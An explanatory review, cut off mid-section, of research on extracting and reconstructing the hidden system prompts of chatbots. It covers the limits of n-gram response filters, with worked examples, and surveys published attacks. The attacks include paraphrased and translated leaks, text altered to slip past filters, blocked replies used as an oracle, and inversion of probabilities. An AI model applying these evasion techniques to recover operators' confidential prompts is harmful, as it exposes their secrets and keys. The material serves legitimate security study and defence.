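# Limits of response-matching defences against the reconstruction of hidden prompts

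## Hidden prompts and what an outsider can observe

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies that build products on these models usually put their own instructions, called a hidden prompt, before the user's text and do not show them to the user. To keep the prompt hidden, some companies use a response-matching filter, which blocks a reply if its wording overlaps with the prompt beyond a set limit, such as a run of five consecutive words. The filter is meant to stop people from getting the model to recite its instructions. It is much less effective against people who work out the instructions from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or from a collection of ordinary replies. Researchers have published methods of both kinds since 2023.

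### Why companies hide prompts, and why some customers object

A hidden prompt is usually a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the operator of a service writes once and the service's software attaches to every conversation. The instructions may cover the model's role, subjects to avoid, the format of answers or how to use other software. For example, a shop's chatbot might have a system prompt with the instruction to give the status and tracking details of whatever order number follows. When a customer types "Order No. 555", the model receives the instruction and the number together as one text.

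That example comes from a court complaint by OpenEvidence (2025), a company with a medical question-answering service for doctors, against a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels" and sued for theft of trade secrets. It alleged, but has not proved, that a co-founder of Pathway had registered under another person's medical credentials and repeatedly tried to make the service disclose the prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after a larger firm, Doximity, bought Pathway, and planned to press the same allegations in a separate case against Doximity. A year later Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported that the two companies had settled.

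Companies have a commercial reason to bring such a suit. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent or download, so the prompt is the part that the company made itself. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that a rival who has the prompt can more or less reproduce the product. People also buy and sell prompts on marketplaces.

Some prompts also hold private material. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent adversarial queries to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and judged that 1,064 of them disclosed their system prompts. All of those prompts contained enough of the application's working logic to clone it. Some also contained details of internal workflows (5.1%), content from private documents (4.7%), the developer's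 personal data (2.9%) or access secrets (1.6%) such as API keys, the passwords one program uses to call another. One popular travel planner's prompt included the key to a map service. Operators do not publish these prompts, so Yang and colleagues confirmed a leak either by asking the developer or by checking that the same content came back in at least seven of ten attempts. Text that the model invents consistently would also pass the repetition test, so the total may be somewhat too high. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction against disclosure.

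Some prompts also contain rules that an attacker would like to read before trying to get round them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a security organisation's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. It says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", that keys and limits belong in software outside the model, and that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching what happens. This is good advice for keys and limits, but it helps less if a company's product is largely the prompt itself, because instructions have to reach the model to have any effect.

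People other than attackers may want to read a hidden prompt. A customer, for example, may reasonably ask what instructions shape the answers it is paying for. The White House's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows vendors to show transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The guidance for applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lets US agencies ask a vendor for system-level prompts and for any system prompt that a reseller has added, but prompts are not on the minimum list of documents that agencies must request. Not all developers keep their prompts secret. A version of the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 is public, and Zhang and colleagues used it to check their own extractions. Recovery methods could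 also serve oversight by exposing prompts written to make a model behave harmfully, as *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) suggests.

### One step of text generation

What an outsider can learn depends on how a reply comes about. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model produces a reply one token at a time, and each token takes the same four operations:

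1. The model processes all the text so far, hidden prompt included, and produces a *hidden state* h, a vector of a few thousand numbers.
2. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W. The result, ℓ = Wh, is a vector of *logits*: one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).
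4. The software picks one token on the basis of these probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the process starts again.

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, or *logprobs*, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They have the same spacing as the logits because taking the logarithm of a softmax output is the same as subtracting one constant from every logit. Someone who sees all the logprobs can therefore recover the logits up to that constant.

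Two common ways to pick the token are *greedy decoding* and *sampling*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input yields the same reply each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1.5, the toy probabilities flatten to 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. At 0.5, they sharpen to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

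A higher temperature makes replies to the same prompt vary more, which helps anyone collecting them as evidence because a duplicate reply adds nothing. For this reason, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, ran each user prompt 64 times at a temperature of 1.5. They conjecture that the small differences between replies to one prompt are informative.

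### What the interface returns

The operations above run on the provider's servers, and an outsider gets only what the provider's programming interface, or API, sends back. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, distinguish several levels of access. From most to least revealing, they are:

- **The full probability vector**, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers have this when they run an open model themselves. Many commercial platforms return less.
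- **Some of the probabilities**, either the logprobs of the top few tokens or those of tokens that the caller names. In 2023 Morris and colleagues described a well-known service that gave out at most the top five.
- **Text plus a logit bias**, a number that the caller may add to the score of a chosen token before the model picks. The caller sees no probabilities but can test how large a push a token needs to win.
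- **Text only**, which is what a person in a chat window gets. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov assume this level and consider it typical of hosted models.

Two people using the same model may have different levels of access. A developer who pays for the API may receive logprobs, while users of the developer's application see only the text it passes on. A company worried about its prompt therefore has to consider what its own product returns, regardless of what the underlying API can return. If the product returns logprobs, a response-matching filter does not examine them, because it compares only text.

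### Leaking and reconstruction

*Prompt leaking* means getting the model to state its hidden prompt, either word for word or in an altered form such as a translation. *Prompt reconstruction* means inferring the prompt from outputs that need not state it. A filter can look for a leaked prompt in the model's replies, but a reconstructed prompt may first appear on the attacker's own computer, after the replies have passed the filter.

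Terminology varies in the literature. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "prompt stealing", which targets valuable system instructions, from "prompt reconstruction", which recovers instruction patterns and worked examples from outputs. That distinction depends partly on the attacker's goal, but for a filter it matters only whether the attack requires a reply that contains the prompt.

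Reconstruction fits awkwardly with existing ideas of fair play, as the complaint by OpenEvidence shows. OpenEvidence accepted that companies test rivals' products by their ordinary outputs, and compared this to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. It objected to tricking a system into revealing its inputs, which it likened to sneaking onto the premises for the recipe. Reconstruction tries to recover those inputs from ordinary outputs, so it resembles both practices.

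Morris and colleagues named the technical problem *language-model inversion*. Inversion tries to recover a prompt from a language model's output, usually with a second model, the *inverter*, trained on many examples of prompts and the target model's outputs. Morris, Zhang, Nazir and their respective colleagues all built their inverters from T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. After training for inversion, the encoder turns the whole input, which consists of the observed probabilities or replies, into a series of vectors. The decoder then draws on those vectors to write a guess at the prompt, token by token.

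An attacker may target either the system prompt of a service they can use or a prompt that another user wrote. In the first case, the prompt stays fixed and the attacker chooses the questions, so each answer gives more evidence about the same hidden text. Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered about 100 queries realistic, given costs and rate limits. In the second case, the attacker sees only what the other user published, perhaps a single piece of text, and cannot ask for more. A response-matching filter has no obvious role here, because the reply went to the person who wrote the prompt and there was no reason to block it.

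### Scoring a recovered prompt

Published accuracy figures come from several measures, which can give the same guess very different scores. Suppose the true system prompt is "Answer only questions about wine and never mention a price", and an attacker reconstructs it as "Only answer questions about wine and omit prices". Each word counts as one token, and capitals are ignored.

*Exact match* is the share of prompts recovered word for word, so this guess does not count as a match. The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues uses the same name for a looser test, which a guess passes if it contains every sentence of the prompt, even with extra text around them. Their exact-match figures are therefore not comparable with those of the inversion papers.

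*Token F1* counts shared tokens regardless of order. Six of the guess's eight words occur in the prompt, so precision is 0.75, and six of the prompt's ten words occur in the guess, so recall is 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.67. The score can mislead because it ignores word order. For example, "Never answer questions about wine and only mention a price" uses exactly the ten words of the true prompt, so it scores a perfect 1.0 even though it means roughly the opposite.

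*BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, scores a guess by the runs of words it shares with the original. The usual form calculates the share of the guess's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original (6/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5 here) and takes the geometric mean of these shares. A penalty lowers the score if the guess is shorter than the original. The wine guess gets about 0.30, or 30 on the 100-point scale that the papers use. Its longest run in common with the prompt, "questions about wine and", has four words, one too few to trigger a filter set at five.

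The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang and colleagues (2023) count a prompt as approximately recovered if this list covers at least 90% of the prompt's tokens. The guess matches five of the ten words ("only questions about wine and"), so it fails at 50%. The reversed sentence, whose token F1 was misleadingly high, also fails, at 80%.

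*Cosine similarity* is meant to compare meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Researchers disagree about how useful it is. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues prefer it to the other measures because someone cloning an application needs a prompt with the same meaning, not the original wording. Nazir and colleagues leave it out because scores tend to be very high whatever the method. Results from Morris and colleagues support this concern. When they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess prompts from a few examples, the guesses scored only 3 to 6 on BLEU but 75 to 79 out of 100 on cosine similarity. With that embedding model, a score in the high seventies is close to what a poor guess gets, and the differences that matter are between scores in the nineties.

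In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added another check. They asked GPT-4o whether the true and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs, and reported the share of yes answers. This is closer to what a copier cares about, but it relies on a model's prediction, since the check doesn't involve running the two prompts and comparing their outputs.

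## How response-matching filters decide, and what they stop

A response-matching filter compares the model's finished reply with a stored copy of the hidden prompt before the user sees the reply. Published designs differ in how they measure overlap and in what they show the user instead of a blocked reply.

### Rules based on shared wording

The best-known rule uses *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returns an empty reply whenever the model's text and the prompt have a 5-gram in common. If G₅(x) stands for the set of all 5-grams in a text x, the filter blocks a reply r to protect a prompt p when

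G₅(r) ∩ G₅(p) ≠ ∅

Any run of five consecutive words shared with the prompt triggers the filter, wherever it occurs in the reply. The filter treats a thousand-word reply containing one such run the same way as a full copy of the prompt.

The filter in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) sends a fixed refusal if the reply contains the whole prompt, or if the two share a run of words longer than a threshold, λ. With λ set at four words, the second condition is the same as the 5-gram rule. The first condition matters only for prompts no longer than λ, because any longer prompt that appears whole also meets the second condition.

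A gentler option is to remove the matching text and send the rest. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, tested a filter that deletes any sentence of the reply identical to a sentence of the prompt. They chose whole sentences because a reply may share many tokens with the prompt without being similar in meaning, so deleting matching tokens would spoil ordinary answers.

### A worked example

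Suppose a bike shop's chatbot has this 20-word prompt: "You work for a bike shop. Returns are free within thirty days of purchase. Never offer discounts above ten percent." If the filter ignores capitals and punctuation, the prompt contains 16 5-grams (20 − 5 + 1), from "you work for a bike" to "offer discounts above ten percent". The shop wants customers to know its returns policy but would prefer to keep the discount limit private.

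If a user gets the model to recite the prompt, the reply contains all 16 5-grams and the filter blocks it. But the model might instead paraphrase the prompt: "I'm the assistant of a cycle store. Customers have a month to send things back at no cost, and I can't take more than a tenth off any price." This reply reveals everything in the prompt, including the discount limit, but it shares only the words "of" and "a" with the prompt, so the filter lets it through.

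Most ordinary answers also pass. "A squeaky chain usually needs cleaning and a drop of oil," for example, shares no two consecutive words with the prompt. But if a customer asks about returns, the model could well answer, "Returns are free within thirty days of purchase, so your helmet still qualifies." That sentence repeats eight consecutive words of the prompt, and so four of its 5-grams. The customer then gets an empty reply, even though the model did what the shop wanted.

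The operator can try to fix this by changing n:

| Reply | Longest run shared with the prompt | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 7 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recital of the prompt | 20 words | block | block | block | block |
| "Returns are free within thirty days of purchase, so your helmet still qualifies." | 8 words | block | block | block | pass |
| "One of my rules is to never offer discounts above ten percent." | 6 words | block | block | pass | pass |
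| "You can send the helmet back free of charge within thirty days." | 3 words | block | pass | pass | pass |
| The paraphrase | 1 word | pass | pass | pass | pass |

No value of n gets all five replies right. At n = 3, the filter blocks even a returns answer in the model's own words, because "within thirty days" is hard to avoid. At n = 9, it allows the answers customers need but also lets the model state the discount limit word for word. The harmless answer about returns shares a longer run of words with the prompt than the leaked discount rule does, so any n low enough to stop the leak also blocks the answer. Only n = 1 would catch the paraphrase, but it would also block every reply that contains the word "a".

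*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. The filter blocks common phrases if n is too low and misses real copies if n is too high. The trade-off is probably harder for hidden prompts, since operators often put facts into a prompt so that the model will pass them on. An operator could block fewer legitimate answers by comparing replies only with the sentences it wants to keep secret. In the example, that would let the answers about returns through and still stop the discount rule at n = 5, but it would not stop the paraphrase.

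A filter can also avoid empty replies by stepping in while the model is writing. Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter for training data. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a forbidden n-gram. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to use a different one. The filter prevented all exact copying without reducing the model's performance on other tasks. But the models often produced a near copy instead, with changed punctuation, a misspelled word or a synonym.

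A filter like this might turn the bike shop's prompt into "You work for a bicycle shop. Returns are free inside thirty days of purchase. Don't offer discounts above ten per cent." The text differs from the prompt at every fifth word, so no 5-gram matches, but the discount limit is still clear. Researchers can also miss a near copy like this when they count leaks. It keeps 16 of the prompt's 20 words in order, or 80%, but Zhang and colleagues require 90%, so they would count it as a failed extraction.

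### Similarity thresholds

A filter can calculate a similarity score for the whole reply, instead of looking for shared runs of text, and block the reply if the score is above a cutoff. Hui and colleagues suggested this as a future defence but did not test it.

The filter's decisions depend heavily on how it scores similarity. A score based on shared words would rank the bike shop's replies in the wrong order, because the harmless answer about returns contains eight of the prompt's 20 words and the paraphrase contains only two. A score based on meaning, such as the cosine similarity of embeddings, would probably rate the paraphrase higher. The operator would still need a cutoff that separates the two replies, and that may be hard to find. A harmless answer about returns is also close in meaning to a prompt about returns, and even poor guesses at a prompt can get high embedding scores.

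Ippolito and colleagues had a similar concern about BLEU. They counted a text as a near copy of training data if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They advised against simply using this test as a filter, because a person might not consider every flagged text a copy, so the filter might block many legitimate outputs.

One published test indicates how such a threshold performs, although it concerned retrieved documents and not system prompts. Some services look up documents related to a question and give them to the model with the question, so these documents are also hidden text. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, tampered with a model's training data so that a secret trigger word made the model output the documents, verbatim or reworded. They then blocked any output whose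 entities (roughly, the names and specific terms in it) overlapped with the documents by more than 95%. This cut the success rate of verbatim extraction from 97.0% to zero, but that of reworded extraction only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

The test covered one small model and one set of medical questions. Its 95% cutoff was also lenient. A lower cutoff would presumably have caught more of the reworded documents, but it would also have blocked more legitimate answers, which are supposed to draw on the documents.

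### Tests on the models of 2023

Zhang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of a filter for hidden prompts in a 2023 study. They attacked 11 models from four families, GPT (3.5 and 4), Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. Their 853 test prompts comprised 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 prompts that give the model a role, such as food critic. They sent most models 105 queries per prompt, each designed to make the model repeat its instructions. A separate model then compared the replies and picked the one most likely to be genuine, on the theory that text found in several replies is less likely to be invented.

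Without a filter, this attack recovered at least 90% of the tokens for most prompts on every model. Averaged over the three sets, the share of prompts recovered ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B. The 5-gram filter reduced the success rate to 0% on Vicuna-1.5-13B (from 94%), GPT-3.5 (from 87.5%) and GPT-4 (from 86%). The attack depended on verbatim repetition, which the filter is very good at stopping.

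The researchers then had the model alter its text in ways that they could undo afterwards. They tried this on three models and averaged the results over the three prompt sets:

| Model | Prompts recovered, no filter, original attack | Prompts recovered, filter on, altered text | Of these, with every sentence exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% | 17.4% |
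| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% | 34.2% |

The last column gives a share of all prompts, not just the recovered ones. On Llama-2-chat-70B, the success rate with the filter in place ranged from 68% to 80% across prompt sets.

Alpaca's prompts stayed safe mainly because Alpaca was bad at following the instruction to alter its text. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attackers have more ways round a filter when a model is more capable, and that any filter was implausible as a way to prevent extraction as models improved. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they differ in training as well as size. The explanation is still sensible, because a model that is better at following unusual instructions will also be better at altering its text when told to. All three models are much weaker than those companies use today.

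### Later tests

Das and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. They tested their two-condition filter on five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and counted an attack as successful if the reply had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the prompt. Without a defence, their attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in 45.5% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack and the prompt set. With the filter, no attack on either GPT model succeeded in more than 2% of cases.

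This was an easy test for a filter, however, because all three attacks were designed to obtain the exact wording of the prompt with nothing added, and a matching rule detects that kind of reply most reliably. Even so, the filter did badly in a few cases, all of them on a set of very short prompts that give the model a role. One attack still succeeded 32% of the time on Llama-3 and 21% on Gemma-2, and another succeeded 15% of the time on Gemma-2, possibly because a short prompt has few long chunks to match. If the whole prompt is shorter than λ, only the first condition protects it, and changing a single word is enough to get past that condition.

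Hui and colleagues tested the sentence-deleting filter on real applications from Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. They chose applications with public system prompts so that they could check their results. With the filter on, four older attacks recovered no prompts word for word. The researchers' own attack, which obtained altered text and then restored it, recovered 30%. Without the added filter, the same attack had recovered 68% of the prompts from 50 Poe applications.

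The most recent models in these tests are those of Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, who used the 5-gram filter as a baseline for a defence of their own that adds protective text to the prompt. They ran 59 published attack templates against three OpenAI models, then ran the same templates again with an added request for the answer in another language. Another language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the prompt. On 30 application-style prompts, the average success rates were:

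| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates, no filter | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Original templates, 5-gram filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Other-language requests, no filter | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| Other-language requests, 5-gram filter | 32% | 48% | 11% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter stopped nearly all the successful attacks that used the original templates, but only about a fifth of those that asked for output in another language. A second set of 30 prompts showed the same pattern. These rates are averages over single attacks. In the 2023 figures, a prompt counts as lost if the best guess from many queries was right, so the two studies are not directly comparable. An attacker who can send all 59 templates needs only one to work.

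The filter was also much less effective on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-4.1-mini against the original templates, apparently because GPT-5-mini mostly paraphrased its prompt when it leaked it, which left the filter little to match. Without a defence, GPT-4.1-mini gave near-verbatim copies of its prompt in 61% of attacks. GPT-5-mini did so in only 2%, although the judge found the prompt's meaning in 42% of its replies. If other new models also paraphrase, a 5-gram filter will stop fewer leaks than the older results suggest, even when attackers don't try to evade it.

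These studies tested filters only on attacks and did not count how many legitimate answers the filters blocked. An attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that a filter is usable, since a filter that blocked every reply would also achieve it. All the attacks also needed a reply that contained the prompt in some form, which a better filter might in principle recognise, whereas reconstruction needs no such reply.

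### What a blocked reply gives away

Outsiders can sometimes infer that a service has a filter from the way the filter fails. Zhang and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, disclosed its instructions when they asked in Japanese, but not when they made the same request in English. They thought it likely that a filter checked replies for the prompt's exact wording, but they had no confirmation. A model that had learned to refuse such requests more firmly in English would have behaved in much the same way.

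Copilot, GitHub's assistant for programmers, is a clearer case, although its filter protects training data, not a prompt. It has a setting to block suggestions that match public code. According to Ippolito and colleagues, the filter acts on matches of about 150 characters. When they had Copilot complete a famous function from a video game, it stopped partway through, but it wrote out the rest after they changed the variable names.

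When a 5-gram filter returns an empty reply, the user learns that the text the model has just produced shares at least five consecutive words with the hidden prompt. A user who can get the model to say a particular sentence can therefore use the filter to check guesses about the prompt. Guessing at random would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different 5-grams, but someone who has already worked out a likely wording from the service's ordinary answers has only a few candidates to check. The filter would then help the user tell genuine pieces of the prompt from ones the model has made up, a task for which Zhang and colleagues had to train a separate model.

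Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that this kind of leak is a practical problem for filters that protect training data. A *side channel* is a way of learning a secret from the behaviour of the system around it, such as its error messages. By observing what a filter blocked, they could tell almost perfectly whether a given text was in the training data. They used this to find the exact cutoff date of Copilot's training data and to extract private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model. The method works even if the model has not memorised the keys, because the information comes from the filter.

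None of these studies tried the same thing on a hidden prompt, but a prompt filter also compares replies with a secret text and reacts visibly to a match. A match may reveal more about a prompt than about training data, because a prompt is often no longer than a page, while training data runs to billions of words and the match could be anywhere in it.

Operators can make a block harder to notice, but each method has a drawback. The fixed refusal that Das and colleagues use is as easy to recognise as an empty reply. Deleting single sentences is less obvious, but the gap can show an attentive user which sentence matched. The software could also discard the blocked reply and rerun the model until a reply passes. Ippolito and colleagues point out that this fails when the model is too confident in the forbidden text, because each new attempt repeats it and the user gets no reply.

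## Why a reply can reveal a prompt it does not repeat

A response-matching filter checks how much of the hidden prompt's wording a single reply contains. But a prompt is secret only if outsiders can't work it out from everything they have seen. A reply can therefore pass the filter even if outsiders can work out the prompt, or fail it even if they can't.

### Overlap and information

Probability theory describes an attacker's knowledge as a distribution over candidate prompts. Before seeing any replies, the attacker gives each candidate p a probability P(p). The attacker then sends queries q₁ to qₙ in separate conversations and gets replies r₁ to rₙ. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities are

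P(p | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ P(p) × P(r₁ | q₁, p) × … × P(rₙ | qₙ, p)

Each factor is the probability that the model would give that reply to that query if p were the hidden prompt. A reply is informative if some candidates make it more likely than others do. The formula contains no term for shared wording, which is all the filter measures. (If the filter visibly blocks a reply, the block is itself an output and gets its own factor.)

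A reply can overlap with the prompt and reveal almost nothing. Many system prompts include the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." A 5-gram filter blocks a reply that repeats this sentence, because the reply shares five consecutive words with the prompt. But an attacker would have guessed the sentence anyway.

A reply can also reveal part of a prompt without repeating it. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the bike shop's discount limit to either five or ten percent. The attacker asks for eight percent off, and the chatbot answers, "Sure, I can do that." If the chatbot follows its instructions, the limit must be ten percent. The reply shares no words with the prompt, and better text matching would not help, because any shop might say the same thing.

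To rule out this kind of inference completely, the shop would need replies that are statistically independent of the prompt, meaning that all candidate prompts, including no prompt at all, produce the same distribution of replies to every query a user could send. The factors in Bayes' rule would then cancel out, and the attacker would learn nothing. But the prompt would also have no effect on any reply, so it would serve no purpose. A useful prompt therefore leaks some information to a user who asks the right questions.

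This argument does not determine how much information leaks. A rule that affects one query in a million is unlikely to come up. Two differently worded prompts may also produce practically the same replies, and then the attacker can't tell which one the shop uses. The exact wording would be safe in that case, but a competitor could copy the chatbot with either version.

### How evidence adds up

Small differences become strong evidence over many replies. Suppose an attacker thinks the bike shop uses one of two prompts, A or B, and considers them equally likely. Prompt A includes an instruction to promote the shop's repair service and prompt B does not. The chatbot mentions repairs in 60% of replies under A and 40% under B. Each reply that mentions repairs multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reply that doesn't divides them by 1.5.

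If A is the real prompt, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 nats per reply

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but with natural logarithms. The average is called the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, and it measures how fast evidence builds up for the true prompt over the other one. A single reply provides little evidence, since 0.081 nats corresponds to odds of only 1.08 to 1. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov collected 64 replies per prompt in 2024. That many independent replies would give 5.19 nats on average, or odds of about 180 to 1, even if none of them contained a phrase from the prompt.

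A set of 64 replies would still favour the wrong prompt about 4% of the time. A safer method is to keep collecting replies until the evidence is strong enough, which is called a sequential probability ratio test. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses this test to analyse attacks on language models. In our example, an attacker who stops when one kind of reply is 12 ahead of the other picks the right prompt more than 99% of the time, after about 59 replies on average.

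A real attack is harder than this. The replies have to be independent, so sending the same query 64 times to a model that uses greedy decoding would provide only one piece of evidence. The attacker also has to estimate the 60% and 40% figures, probably by running both prompts on the same model or a similar one. Most importantly, a real attacker isn't choosing between two known prompts, because the hidden prompt could be almost any text.

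A longer list requires more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Kaneko and Baldwin use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to calculate a minimum. If there are K equally likely prompts and each reply carries I bits of information about which one is in use, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least this many replies:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

The quantity I is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty. The first reply in the repairs example reduces it by 0.029 bits. At that rate, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of picking the wrong prompt needs at least about 580 replies for a million candidates and about 1,200 for a trillion. Real replies may carry much more information, because they contain many words rather than one yes-or-no feature.

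The formula gives only a lower limit, however, and ignores the work of finding the right prompt. An attacker with enough replies to single out one text among a trillion still can't realistically check every candidate.

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested seven models and found that attacks needed fewer queries when the interface revealed more information. Attacks needed about a thousand queries with text alone and about a hundred when the interface also showed logits. These attacks tried to make the model output protected text or harmful content, so these query counts don't apply to reconstruction.

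### Secrets in stories and lists of numbers

A secret in a model's prompt may influence what the model writes even when it is told not to reveal it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in the system prompts of seven models, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word did not appear in any of the stories, so a filter for that word would have blocked none of them, but a model whose secret was "violin" wrote about an elegant stringed instrument.

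Each model then saw two of its own stories, written with different secret words, and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Llama 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were right 78% to 79% of the time, and Opus was right 87% of the time with DeepSeek's stories. In a harder test, the models had up to 20 guesses at the word and no list to choose from. Opus named the secret word in 14 of 30 attempts.

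A stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word made most models write about something conspicuously different. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives too fast. When Opus had to match words to stories written under this instruction, it was right only 25% of the time. An attacker who knows about the instruction can still use these answers by reversing them. The instruction did make the word much harder to name outright. Across all seven models, successful guesses fell from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210.

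Other kinds of writing leaked less. Results for short jokes were close to chance, largely because models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret word was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. This is close to full independence, in which a reply doesn't depend on the prompt and so can't reveal it. Some models also leaked less than others. GPT-5.4 scored 42% on its own stories, slightly worse than chance, while Opus scored 43% on the same stories and DeepSeek 50%.

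A typical system prompt is meant to affect the replies, so it may well leave stronger traces than a single word that has nothing to do with the task.

Replies can carry information about a prompt even if they contain no words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, gave an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. They had it continue lists of random numbers and kept 10,000 correctly formatted answers. They then searched for the system prompt that would make the same model most likely to produce those numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal, though the wording differed from the original. For example, when the original prompt began "You love cats", the search produced a description of an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love for cats.

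A 5-gram filter would have found nothing to block in these lists. Extracting the information was difficult, though. Seven established search methods failed to identify the animal in any of their 20 runs. The successful method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which users of a closed commercial model do not have.

### Traces in the probabilities

The probabilities behind a reply carry more information than the reply itself. Morris and colleagues measured how long a single word continues to affect these probabilities. They had GPT-4 replace one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a close synonym, then ran both versions through Llama-2 7B and compared the next-token probabilities at increasing distances from the changed word.

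The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell towards zero as the distance grew. As in the repairs example, someone who sees only the tokens the model picks would then need a great many of them to tell the two versions apart. The researchers also wrote each probability as a 16-bit number and counted the bits that differed. This count, called the Hamming distance, did not fall to zero.

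The two measures give different results because KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens. If the probability of a rare token changes from 0.000010 to 0.000012, the KL divergence hardly changes, and the token will almost never appear in a reply. But the stored bits do change, and anyone who receives the full list of probabilities can see the difference. Much of the evidence about earlier text is therefore in the probabilities of tokens that the model is very unlikely to use.

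A changed bit shows that the text differs, but not which word changed. Morris and colleagues had to train an inverter to find out whether a program could recover the words from the probabilities.

### Hidden states and exact recovery

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, asked whether two prompts can ever leave exactly the same trace in a model. They looked at the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the vector from which the model computes its next logits. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. They proved that the function from prompts to hidden states is injective with probability one under these conditions:

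- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are *real-analytic*, a strict form of smoothness that common components such as the GELU activation function satisfy.
- Its parameters start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, and its developers train it with a finite number of gradient-descent steps of ordinary size.

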